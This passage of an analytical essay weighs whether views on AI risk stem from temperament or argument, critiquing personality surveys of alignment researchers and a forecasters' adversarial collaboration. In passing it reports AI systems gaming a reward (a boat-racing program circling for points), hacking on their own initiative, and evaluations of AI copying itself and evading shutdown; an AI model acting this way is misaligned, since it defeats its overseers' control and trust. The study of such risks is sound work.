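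Cegłowski also claims that anyone persuaded by AI risk has to adopt a set of other beliefs, including tiny machines that can make anything, immortality and the conquest of the galaxy. This is too strong, because Bengio has explained his concern at length without relying on any of them. People who hold one of these beliefs may well be more likely to hold the others. But at least one strange belief seems rare even in the AI labs, where we might expect to find it. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has spent a lot of time with AI subcultures, told Qureshi about someone who thought superintelligent AIs deserved to survive more than humans do, but she didn't think this view was common in the labs.

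His other claim is that the belief is hard to give up. But Torres left the movement, Kokotajlo became substantially more optimistic in 2026, and so did Bengio. According to Torres, Yudkowsky moved in the other direction, looking forward to superhuman AI until he grew more anxious about it in the early 2000s. Religions lose members too, so a few examples can't settle whether the claim is right. It would be more useful to know whether people's worry decreases when the evidence is reassuring.

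That would have been hard to find out in 2016. Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because it was fun to think about but could not be tested with the technology of the time. That was mostly fair, though the same year OpenAI's boat-racing program learned to go in circles to score points. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (June 2026) repeated the remark but left out his qualification about current technology. Three months later, OpenAI shelved a model because of how it had behaved in tests. Investigators can now ask concerned researchers in advance which test results would make them less worried, and then see whether those results do.

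## Personality tests given to AI alignment researchers

Temperament is easier to test than religious instinct, because psychologists have questionnaires that measure lasting traits. If anxious people are more likely to think AI is dangerous, concerned researchers should score higher than skeptical ones on neuroticism, the tendency to feel worry and other negative emotions. Nobody seems to have made that comparison. The closest study is a survey that AE Studio, a technology company that also works on AI safety, ran in early 2024.

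### The AE Studio survey

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the answers of about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. AE Studio, which ran the survey, also surveyed about 250 effective altruists. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on the websites LessWrong and the EA Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible person. Alignment researchers were eligible if they had current funding, and effective altruists if they spent more than five hours a week on a cause.

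Most of the alignment researchers were under 30, and 84% were men. Some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta and others at small nonprofits, and 18% said they led or helped lead an organization. One reader suspected that the survey had mainly attracted junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the respondents had funding and about 75% had done this work for more than a year. Both could be right, since someone with just over a year's experience is still fairly junior.

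Respondents answered questions about the Big Five traits, moral values, self-control, willingness to take risks and willingness to wait for a larger reward. They then rated how much they agreed with statements about AI. More than 60% of the alignment researchers supported "pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". Berg explained in a forum comment that he wanted to know whether researchers found the current pace acceptable. The wording works well enough for that purpose, although it combines two policies.

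The alignment researchers scored higher than the general population in neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, with the largest gap in neuroticism. The effective altruists scored higher on the same four traits and on agreeableness. Berg and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to negative emotion may be one reason people become interested in AI safety. They also describe alignment researchers as cautious because fewer than 15% were strongly inclined to take risks. But they give no figure for the general population, where the share might be just as low.

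However, leaders of alignment organizations were unusually likely to call themselves optimists. There were only about 22 of them, and optimists may be more likely to lead organizations of any kind. Still, a gloomy temperament is not necessary for a career in AI safety.

Alignment researchers also misjudged one another. Most didn't expect human-level AI within five years, but they thought most of their colleagues did. They were more hopeful about making progress on alignment before then than they expected their colleagues to be. If people inside the field overestimate how alarmed it is, outsiders who explain that alarm by temperament may be overestimating it too.

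### How the comparison group can reverse a result

The "general population" in AE Studio's comparison was a group of Brazilians. *Evaluating the complete (44-item), short (20-item) and ultra-short (10-item) versions* (Mastrascusa, Antunes and colleagues, 2023) had tested a personality questionnaire on 3,565 adults recruited through social media and e-mails to universities between September and November 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. More than 70% were women, and 44% lived in a single state.

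A comparison group with a different mix of men and women can reverse a result. Suppose men average 2.0 on a neuroticism scale and women 2.6, and a field has 84 men and 16 women who each score 0.1 above the average for their sex. The field's average is about 2.2. A comparison group that is 75% women averages 2.45, so the field looks unusually calm even though everyone in it is slightly more neurotic than the average for their sex.

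Women tend to score higher than men on neuroticism, so the Brazilian comparison should have made alignment researchers look less neurotic than they were. They still scored higher, and a comparison with people of the same sex would probably have widened the gap. The effects of other problems are harder to predict, including the differences in country and language, the pandemic, and how each team calculated its scores.

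Mastrascusa and colleagues had people answer on a scale from 1 to 5, but their table of typical scores runs from 0 to 5. Berg and colleagues say only that they made the scores start at zero. Someone who always chooses the middle answer averages 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5. Comparing scores from the last two scales would shift a whole group by half a point, or about 0.4 standard deviations on the longer of the two questionnaires that Mastrascusa and colleagues recommend. That is enough to create a false difference in personality or hide a real one.

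The 2018 EA Survey, a regular survey of the effective altruism movement, found the opposite for neuroticism. About 1,500 people answered its personality questions, and the analysts compared them with people of the same sex and age. Male effective altruists were less neurotic than other men. Among those aged 21 to 30, the gap was about 0.39 standard deviations, so the average effective altruist in that group was less neurotic than roughly 65% of men his age.

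| | AE Studio, 2024 | EA Survey, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists | About 250, all active for more than five hours a week | About 1,500, with any level of involvement |
| Personality test | Short form of the Big Five Inventory | Ten Item Personality Inventory |
| Comparison group | Brazilian adults, mostly women | People of the same sex and age |
| Neuroticism | Higher than the comparison group | Lower among men |

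The effective altruists in AE Studio's survey were more active in the movement than the 2018 respondents, but this doesn't seem to explain the reversal. Even among 2018 respondents who volunteered for more than five hours a week, neuroticism was lower than in AE Studio's sample. The movement's mix of ages and sexes had also barely changed since 2018. The most likely causes are therefore the different questions and comparison groups, along with differences in who chose to respond.

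AE Studio's respondents may have been unusual in other ways. They rated AI risk as less promising to work on than global health or animal welfare. In a comment on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, AE Studio's account of both surveys, David Moss of the EA Survey objected that respondents in much larger samples rated AI risk almost level with global poverty and well ahead of animal welfare.

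The choice of questions clearly affected the results for agreeableness, which were also higher in AE Studio's survey. In 2018 many effective altruists said they were sympathetic and warm, but many also said they were critical and quarrelsome. AE Studio's test had no questions about disagreeable traits like these, so it gave people less opportunity to seem disagreeable. One suggestion was that effective altruists took "critical" to mean "good at critical thinking", which has more to do with openness. But in the 2018 data, answers to that question were almost uncorrelated (−0.001) with answers to the openness questions.

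Comparing AE Studio's two groups with each other avoids most of these problems, since both took the same test in the same months. AE Studio reported that effective altruists were more conscientious and more agreeable than alignment researchers, but it didn't report a difference in neuroticism. If neuroticism draws people to AI safety in particular, and not just to trying to improve the world, we would expect alignment researchers to be more neurotic than the effective altruists, many of whom worked on causes unrelated to AI, such as global health.

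### Predicting opinions from traits

AE Studio also tested whether personality predicts alignment researchers' opinions, which is closer to what temperament explanations claim. It used a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. Each tree is built from a random selection of people and traits. It sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether their openness score is above 3 and whether their self-control score is below 2, and then predicts their opinion. The method uses the most common prediction among the trees.

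Berg and colleagues say the forest predicted researchers' positions significantly better than chance, but they show its accuracy only in a chart. The most useful trait for predicting responses to the statement about pausing or slowing AI was how highly people valued liberty.

Better-than-chance accuracy may not show that personality helps predict researchers' views. If 62% of researchers support a pause, a program that ignores personality and always guesses "support" will be right 62% of the time. A random forest with 58% accuracy would do better than a coin flip but worse than that program. Berg and colleagues set the random forest to give rare answers as much weight as common ones, but this solves the problem only if they also measured its accuracy that way.

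Luck is another possible explanation. If the forest was tested on 25 people it wasn't trained on, coin flips would reach 60% accuracy about one time in five. Even with all 125 people, coin flips would usually be right between 41% and 59% of the time. Testing many statements also makes a lucky result more likely, since at the usual 5% threshold, about one in 20 statements unrelated to personality will appear related to it.

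Anyone can check whether the result could be luck, because AE Studio put its code and the anonymous answers online in the *alignment survey dashboard*. They could shuffle the opinions at random among the respondents, which removes any real link with personality, then retrain the forest, and repeat this 1,000 times. If the forest did as well on only two of the shuffled versions as on the real answers, there would probably be a real link, but if it did as well on 200, its success would be unimpressive.

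Berg later wrote in a comment that liberty "generally mediates" researchers' willingness to support a pause. This link seems plausible, but valuing liberty in this questionnaire includes resisting excessive government control, and governments would probably have to enforce a pause. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous may still oppose a pause because they distrust governments. That distrust seems more like a political opinion than a temperament, and it affects what people want to do about the danger rather than how large they think it is.

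Other results from the random forest are less convincing. Berg and colleagues find it intriguing that self-control was the most useful trait for predicting whether researchers saw promise in ways of controlling AI. But a random forest always ranks one trait highest, and it is easy to think of a reason afterwards. If compassion had ranked highest, someone could have said that compassionate people want to protect humanity.

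Berg and colleagues also found that researchers who were less willing to wait for a larger reward tended to be more interested in theoretical work. The correlation was 0.19 (*p* = 0.03), so this trait accounts for less than 4% of the variation in interest. If they tested 30 unrelated pairs of traits and opinions, they would have about a 60% chance of finding at least one correlation this strong by luck.

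A student's analysis of the 2018 EA Survey had a similar problem. For each of 11 causes, she compared people who called it the top priority with people who thought it deserved no resources, on five personality traits. Ten of the 55 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about three, so some of the differences may be real. But the strongest, between conscientiousness and concern about climate change, had a *p*-value of 0.009, and a strict correction for 55 comparisons would require one below about 0.0009.

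She had written down three predictions in advance, including that people who prioritized AI safety would be more open to experience, and all three failed. She had also expected people who prioritized mental health to be less emotionally stable, but this was the trait on which the two groups were most alike. Some of her other results may have been due to sex differences. Women in the survey were much more supportive of work on climate change, for instance, and they may also have been more conscientious.

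The EA Survey's own analysts used a better method, which included people with moderate views and took age and sex into account. They found that none of the Big Five traits, including neuroticism, predicted a preference for causes aimed at the long-term future, such as reducing the risks from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons. People less inclined to see things from others' perspectives were slightly more likely to prefer these causes. The neuroticism result is probably the best evidence that anxiety doesn't explain why some effective altruists focus on AI and others on global poverty. It is still weak, because the test had only two questions for each trait and AI was only one of several causes in the group.

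### A better design from research on philosophers

The philosopher and psychologist William James claimed in 1907 that a philosopher's temperament biases him more strongly than his arguments do. In *The psychology of philosophy* (2021), Yaden and Anderson tested whether philosophers' traits predict their views. They e-mailed 3,683 people at leading philosophy departments and elsewhere, and advertised online. They kept the complete answers of 314 professional philosophers, 264 of them professors.

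The participants answered 30 standard questions about philosophy, such as whether God exists and whether people have free will. Yaden and Anderson took the questions from an earlier survey, so they could check whether their participants' views were typical, and they mostly were. People on both sides of each question took the same tests of personality, well-being, numerical ability and much else. Yaden and Anderson also published their main predictions before analyzing the data.

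They treated each possible answer as a separate view, for 70 in all. To avoid chance findings, they multiplied each *p*-value by 70 before deciding whether a trait was linked to a view. After this correction, none of the Big Five traits predicted any view. The table gives some of the links they did find, along with one they predicted in advance and so tested without the correction. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, and its square gives the share of the variation that the two measures have in common.

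| Trait or experience | Philosophical view | Correlation | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious experience | God exists | 0.63 | 40% |
| Right-leaning politics | Libertarian politics | 0.36 | 13% |
| Right-leaning politics | God exists | 0.32 | 10% |
| Dissatisfaction with life | There is no free will | 0.24 | 6% |
| Interest in numbers | Consequences decide what is right | 0.22 | 5% |
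| Depression and anxiety | There is no free will | 0.21 | 4% |
| Agreeableness (uncorrected) | God exists | 0.12 | 1% |

The strongest links are the least surprising. Religious experience may be linked to belief in God because people take the experience as evidence that God exists. The links between politics and political philosophy mostly connect one opinion with another, as does AE Studio's most plausible link, between opposing government control and opposing a pause in AI development. These measures predict views better than neuroticism or agreeableness does, partly because they already contain some of the view being predicted.

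The link between depression and disbelief in free will is closer to what people usually mean by a temperament explanation. But it accounts for only about 4% of the variation, and concluding that nobody has free will might also make a philosopher gloomy. Yaden and Anderson themselves write in *The prejudices of philosophers* that they don't doubt that philosophers reach their views mostly by weighing arguments.

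With 314 people and such a strict correction, their study could detect only correlations of about 0.19 or more, so they might have missed small effects of personality. The correction covered the 70 views but not the roughly 40 traits and other characteristics they measured. At the 5% level, about two of those 40 would be expected to show a link with some view by chance.

Links like these can also disappear when researchers account for other differences. *Great Minds do not Think Alike* (2023) reports two studies of 1,299 philosophers and members of the public. People who scored higher on a test of careful thinking differed from the rest on many philosophical questions. Most of these differences disappeared after controlling for factors such as numerical ability and a preference for open-minded thinking, but people who scored lower were still more likely to believe in God.

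The same design would work for AI risk. Investigators could give concerned and skeptical researchers the same personality test and ask them the AI Impacts surveys' question about extinction. The investigators could then check whether participants' estimates were typical of the field, and separate views of the danger from views on policies such as a pause. If concerned researchers scored 0.39 standard deviations higher on neuroticism, a gap the size of the one among young men in the EA Survey, about 100 people in each group would usually be enough to detect it. Detecting a gap half as large would take about 400 in each group.

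A survey of the general public would be easier, but it wouldn't show how personality affects researchers' views on AI risk. Most people know little about how AI works or the arguments for and against AI risk, so traits such as anxiety may influence their opinions more than those of researchers, who have years of experience with the systems and have probably heard the arguments on both sides.

As with comparisons of employers, investigators would also need to ask researchers about their reasons, to see whether neuroticism still predicts concern among people who agree on, say, how governments would respond. If it doesn't, discussing how governments have responded to earlier dangers could change an anxious researcher's mind about AI risk.

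## Eight weeks of debate between concerned and skeptical forecasters

If people hold their views on AI risk because of arguments, good arguments from the other side should sometimes change those views. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, paid 11 concerned and 11 skeptical people to debate the risk for eight weeks and look for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. Psychologists call this an adversarial collaboration. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), and *Risk Analysis* published an article on it in December 2025.

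### Who took part and what changed

The institute had run a larger tournament in 2022 that included AI experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of predicting world events). The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other. Some readers thought the participants hadn't engaged enough with each other, or that the experts weren't the right people to make the case for AI risk.

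For the new study, the institute chose skeptics who had put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. Nine of the 11 were superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew about AI. To choose them, the institute started from recommendations by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the study. The two groups therefore differed in occupation as well as opinion. Because most of the skeptics weren't AI researchers, the results may not apply to a dispute between two AI researchers, such as Bengio and LeCun.

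The study also defined catastrophe narrowly, as human extinction or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which AI takes control but people live on in large numbers wouldn't count.

Before the debate, the median concerned participant gave such a catastrophe a 25% chance by 2100, and the median skeptic gave it 0.10%. Afterwards, the medians were 20% and 0.12%.

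Little of this small convergence seems to have come from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI risk (GPT-4 had just come out). A fourth had shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, and a fifth gave no reason. Only one mentioned learning something relevant, about how often other species had died out after humans arrived. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, leaving aside one who had made a typing error, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

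### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four hypotheses about why the groups disagreed. The first was that they hadn't engaged enough to understand each other. At the end of the project, participants listed the three best arguments for each side, and the two groups' lists mostly matched. The concerned group knew that skeptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone and that the case for danger was mostly theoretical. The skeptics knew that the concerned group thought AI would be hard to control and that competition would make developers careless.

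However, one commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list when they summarized that group's case. The argument was that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The omission is significant because the skeptics' main argument was nearly the reverse, that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out.

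The study describes its evidence against the first hypothesis as "moderate" in the summary and "strong" in the conclusion. "Moderate" seems more accurate. The median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The institute also gave the skeptics extra reading about AI risk and sessions with experts on it. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the skeptics weren't skeptical just because they hadn't heard the arguments, but weaker evidence that the concerned group had thought hard about the skeptics' objections.

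A lack of convergence isn't unique to AI either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of these scholars had run studies with their opponents, so they had new results to consider. The forecasters mostly had each other's opinions, and someone who has already heard the main arguments can reasonably ignore them when they are repeated.

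### How to score a crux

The second hypothesis was that the groups disagreed because they expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, they should agree much more once they know what happened. Participants and organizers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, and the organizers chose the most promising. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four.

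A participant gave two numbers for each question: the probability that the event would happen, and the probability of catastrophe if it did. The organizers worked out the probability of catastrophe if it didn't. In the study's example, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show an ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and that catastrophe would then be 28% likely. If it doesn't, her estimate must be about 15.7%, because the two possibilities have to average out to 20%:

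0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%

This is a good crux for Alice because she is unsure what will happen, and either outcome would move her estimate noticeably away from 20%.

Scoring a crux for two people is harder. The best-scoring question was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI could devise effective ways of copying itself without help, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off "in the wild".

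The study illustrates the score with a skeptic and a concerned participant, whom it calls Blake and Yael. Blake gave catastrophe a 0.2% chance and Yael gave it 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators find these abilities, Yael's estimate rises to 30.5% and Blake's barely moves, so the gap grows to about 30.3 points. If they don't, Yael's estimate falls to 19.4% and the gap shrinks to 19.2 points. Blake thought evaluators were 15% likely to find the abilities and Yael thought 31.5%, which the study combined into about 22%. Weighting the two gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than at the start. The study measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which makes the reduction 5.35%, reported as "about 5%" in its summary.

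That figure depends heavily on the combined probability. If we use Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because nobody can coherently expect new evidence to push their own estimate in a particular direction. If we use Blake's 15%, the gap falls to about 20.9 points. So the expected convergence comes from the chance that Blake is right about what AI will be able to do by 2030 and Yael notices. Most of the time, nothing alarming would happen and Yael would become somewhat less worried, rather than the two sides meeting in the middle.

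The table gives the median answers to some of the more revealing questions. The risk is the chance of catastrophe by 2100 if the event happens.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
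| Developers disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 30% | 5% | 0.2% |
| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two events | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |

Most of the disagreement would remain after any one of these events, partly because of arithmetic. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't think there is more than a 10% chance that future evidence will raise it to 1%, since 10% of 1% is 0.1%. The low score also applies to each question separately. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how participants' views would change if several surprising things happened together, which might matter much more.

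Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. Whether American economic growth would average 4% a year, and whether the government would require AI to be tested before release, made no difference to the median person in either group.

### The next thousand years

The study found more support for the third hypothesis, that the groups expected different things in the longer term. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of mental work. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450, and three skeptics said it would never happen.

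Skeptics gave several reasons for the long delay. The last few percent of tasks might include many important ones, as with self-driving cars, which can handle most situations but not all. Robots might improve more slowly than software. People might also decide not to use powerful AI widely. The median skeptic thought this was 20% likely by 2100, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

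At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10. The table shows the median probability that at least one would happen in each period. (Medians needn't add up to 100%.)

| Period | Concerned | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
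| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

So the skeptics weren't confident that AI would go well. They mostly thought that if it went badly, this would happen later and probably without killing everyone. Several of them considered even a 1% risk of extinction unacceptably high. This doesn't fit well with explaining their skepticism by denial or cheerfulness, because a person in denial would be unlikely to give a 30% chance of disaster. People may find disasters easier to admit when they are centuries away, but the skeptics also gave a 7.6% chance for this century.

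The agreement is weaker than it looks, though, partly because predicting a very unhappy world is different from predicting human extinction. When the institute asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the groups were still far apart, at 32% and 1%. Also, nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over a thousand years, and many participants said they had little confidence in their own.

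The groups also disagreed about what goals advanced AI would develop. The concerned group thought it would probably develop goals that gave it a reason to kill people or use up the resources they need. Skeptics accepted that such goals were possible but saw no reason to think they were more likely than harmless ones. "It may be equally happy spending all its time during pure math research", one of them wrote.

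### Long arguments and the burden of proof

The fourth hypothesis was that the disagreement about AI came from wider differences in how the two groups thought about the future. Skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents when humans arrived.

One concerned participant said that skeptics listed the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied their probabilities, while concerned participants did the same with the things that must go right. To illustrate, suppose catastrophe requires five failures, each 50% likely given the earlier ones. The risk is then about 3%. If survival instead requires five successes, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, the chance of surviving is about 33%, so the risk is 67%. Both calculations are arithmetically correct,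 and neither uses probabilities that look extreme. Each result depends on whether the listed events really are necessary, and people who begin by assuming that things will go well or badly may never question their list.

Rosenberg and colleagues also observed that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. This could be a lasting habit of mind, perhaps one that draws people to AI safety. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about this explanation. One pointed out that nobody had checked whether the concerned group trusts such arguments on other subjects. The reader suggested that trusting them only on AI might be special pleading for an idea the group is attached to.

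Another reader thought the habit came from the position being defended. No one has ever built a machine that surpasses people at everything, or a technology that kills everyone, so skeptics can simply point to history. Anyone who says the future will be different has to explain why, probably in several steps. On this account, the skeptics would argue the same way if they were defending an unprecedented claim.

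A third reader accepted this but said it didn't help the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good excuse for making them. The reader thought that an argument that fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records is probably not strong enough to be an exception. The reader also suspected the concerned group of bias, since they may be among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster could move to 2 or 3% without losing much. That last point underestimates what superforecasters have to lose. They are known for good judgment, and someone whose reputation rests on resisting exciting predictions might be uncomfortable accepting this one.

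The debate gives some support to the second reader's explanation. The concerned group used historical precedent when they had one, such as the extinction of large mammals, and this kind of evidence led one of them to *lower* an estimate. Skeptics used theory when it suited them. They argued, for instance, that an intelligent machine would often avoid violence and deception because both have downsides, and that advanced machines would want to stop anyone from building deadlier ones, though neither claim has much of a track record.

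A better test would give the same people a topic unrelated to AI on which they had to switch roles. The concerned participants might argue that some long-standing trend will continue, and the skeptics that it will break. If the concerned group still relied more on theory, that preference would look like a trait, but if the groups exchanged styles of argument, it would look like a result of the position.

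### Conscientiousness, openness and peers

After eight weeks with so little convergence, Rosenberg and colleagues wondered how much of each side's belief came from explicit arguments and how much from worldviews that are hard to put into words, or from causes such as motivated reasoning. They mention that skeptics may be more conscientious, since skeptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered e-mail more readily. Some early reviewers of the study guessed that the concerned group might be more open to experience.

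These are ideas for future research, not findings. Nobody gave the participants a personality test. The institute had picked the skeptics from people who had done well in a months-long tournament, so it had selected for diligence. It hadn't selected the concerned group in the same way, and some of them may have been busier. Even a real difference in personality might be between superforecasters and other people, regardless of their views on AI. In the one survey that measured alignment researchers' personalities, they scored higher in conscientiousness than a poorly matched comparison group. The reviewers were guessing about the openness of people whose opinions they already knew.

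Social influence is a more promising explanation, because the study at least has data on it. For skeptics, the most informative question about events before 2030 was whether superforecasters would become more worried. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers, including Neel Nanda and Nate Soares, would halve their estimates. That would reduce the median concerned forecaster's estimate from 25% to 6% but would not change the median skeptic's.

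This might show that people follow their friends, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people expect to be persuaded by whatever persuades their peers. If five researchers you respect all become less worried by 2030, they have probably learned something. An investigator could test the two explanations by telling some participants only that their peers had changed their minds, and telling others the reasons as well. People who found the reasons unconvincing but changed their estimates anyway would be following the group.

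Either way, it matters whom someone trusts. One concerned participant put the chance of catastrophe at 30%, and one skeptic put it at one in a billion. The study calculated that learning whether the alignment researchers had changed their minds would probably leave this pair further apart, because only one of them would give the answer any weight.

### Would demonstrations move the skeptics?

Skeptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would affect them more than theory would. This is a prediction about their own behavior, so events can test it. The obvious test cases are the Hugging Face break-in and the behavior that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

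These incidents come close to what two of the study's questions describe, but don't clearly settle either. One was whether developers would disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after it sought power. Hacking on its own initiative would count as seeking power, but pausing training or shelving a release may not count as disabling the system. The other question, about copying, resources and shutdown, requires much more than a break-in. In an online discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's study, one commenter found its criteria confusing and thought one was far harder than the rest for models built to run on specialized hardware, writing that by human standards it would take a team of engineers.

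Even if both questions had clearly come true, the skeptics' own forecasts imply that their median would have risen only to 0.2% after the first and 1% after the second. A tenfold increase is a serious change of mind, but an observer hoping to see skeptics become alarmed would hardly notice it, because the concerned group would still be at 20% or more.

People may not follow the forecasts they made about themselves, either. Concerned participants mostly said new AI policies wouldn't affect their estimates much, yet three lowered their estimates when governments began to pay attention. The time they spent thinking also affected their forecasts. After ten minutes, the median concerned participant said that two deadly AI incidents of growing size would put their estimate of the risk at 37%. After about an hour on a version of the same question, the median was 17%, below the group's initial estimate.

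Rosenberg and colleagues also warned that people would interpret the same event differently. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is unlikely will tend to assume that an AI that "resists shutdown" did so in some harmless, technical sense. LeCun responded this way to the summer's hacking incidents, which he blamed on leaky test environments. He may be right about the environments, but if skeptics can explain every incident this way, demonstrations won't persuade them any more than theoretical arguments did.

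The participants' published forecasts date from spring 2023, so they can't show whether the incidents changed anyone's mind. Asking the same 22 people again would be the best way to find out. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel could also help, if it compared the same experts' answers from before and after July 2026. Comparing different people at each date would be less reliable, because alarming news may affect who agrees to answer.

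Some of the earlier short-term forecasts can already be checked. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. A Google DeepMind system reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so the superforecasters' date was about ten years too late and the experts' about five. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that a September 2025 follow-up found the same pattern more widely, with superforecasters having given only a 9.7% probability to AI test results that then occurred. The guide is a secondhand source that gets the tournament's date wrong, so the 9.7% figure needs confirming.

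People trust superforecasters mainly because of their record, so errors like these are a reason to trust them somewhat less about AI. The errors don't show that the skeptics are wrong about catastrophe, since most skeptics already expected very capable AI this century. But timing was much of the reason they weren't more worried. One skeptic said that his view of the risk would be "substantially different" for the twenty-second century or later. If AI is arriving sooner than the skeptics expected, they should move some of the risk they placed after 2100 into this century, which would raise their estimates for 2100. If those estimates stay near 0.1% even though the skeptics accept that progress has been faster, their stated reasons won't fully explain their lack of worry, and it would be worth looking for other causes.

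## Whether the disagreement lies in knowledge and argument

The skeptics in the eight-week debate had extra reading and sessions with experts, so they knew the case for AI risk. Most AI researchers have had no such preparation, and some may be unconcerned about AI risk simply because they have never encountered the arguments. Others may know the arguments and reject a particular step. Both would be content explanations. Researchers can look for them by asking AI researchers what they know and believe, or by analyzing the reasons people give in long interviews.

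### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Field invited 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 10% replied. Most of the AI safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the study. Participants said how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety and from ordinary machine learning. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their agreement with nine statements based on objections that AI researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews.

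Respondents who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. On the opposing view, AI is an uncontrollable agent, and sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives toward self-preservation and control. The table gives some of the results, with average agreement for each group.

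| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
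| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The 77% (78% in the paper's abstract) can't be a consensus that the danger is large, because 43% of the participants thought the risks overstated. At least 20% must have agreed with both statements. They presumably think that someone should look into the risk of catastrophe and that other people exaggerate it.

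The two views may also be less separate than the word "cluster" suggests. Field identified them from correlations between answers, which can arise without two distinct groups. Height and weight are correlated, for example, but people don't divide into a tall, heavy group and a short, light one. If half the participants had strongly agreed that future AIs will be mere tools and half had strongly disagreed, the standard deviation would have been 2 points. It was 1.07, so many participants must have answered near the middle.

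### Does knowledge cause worry?

Field also found that the least concerned participants were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. One of these ideas is instrumental convergence, the tendency of machines with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Russell's coffee-fetching machine is an example. Only 21% of participants knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. In the abstract, Field writes that 21% "had heard of" the idea, which understates participants' familiarity with it.

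Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing this research than from disagreeing with it. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was weak, at −0.23, so the two share only about 5% of their variation. Another result looks stronger. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

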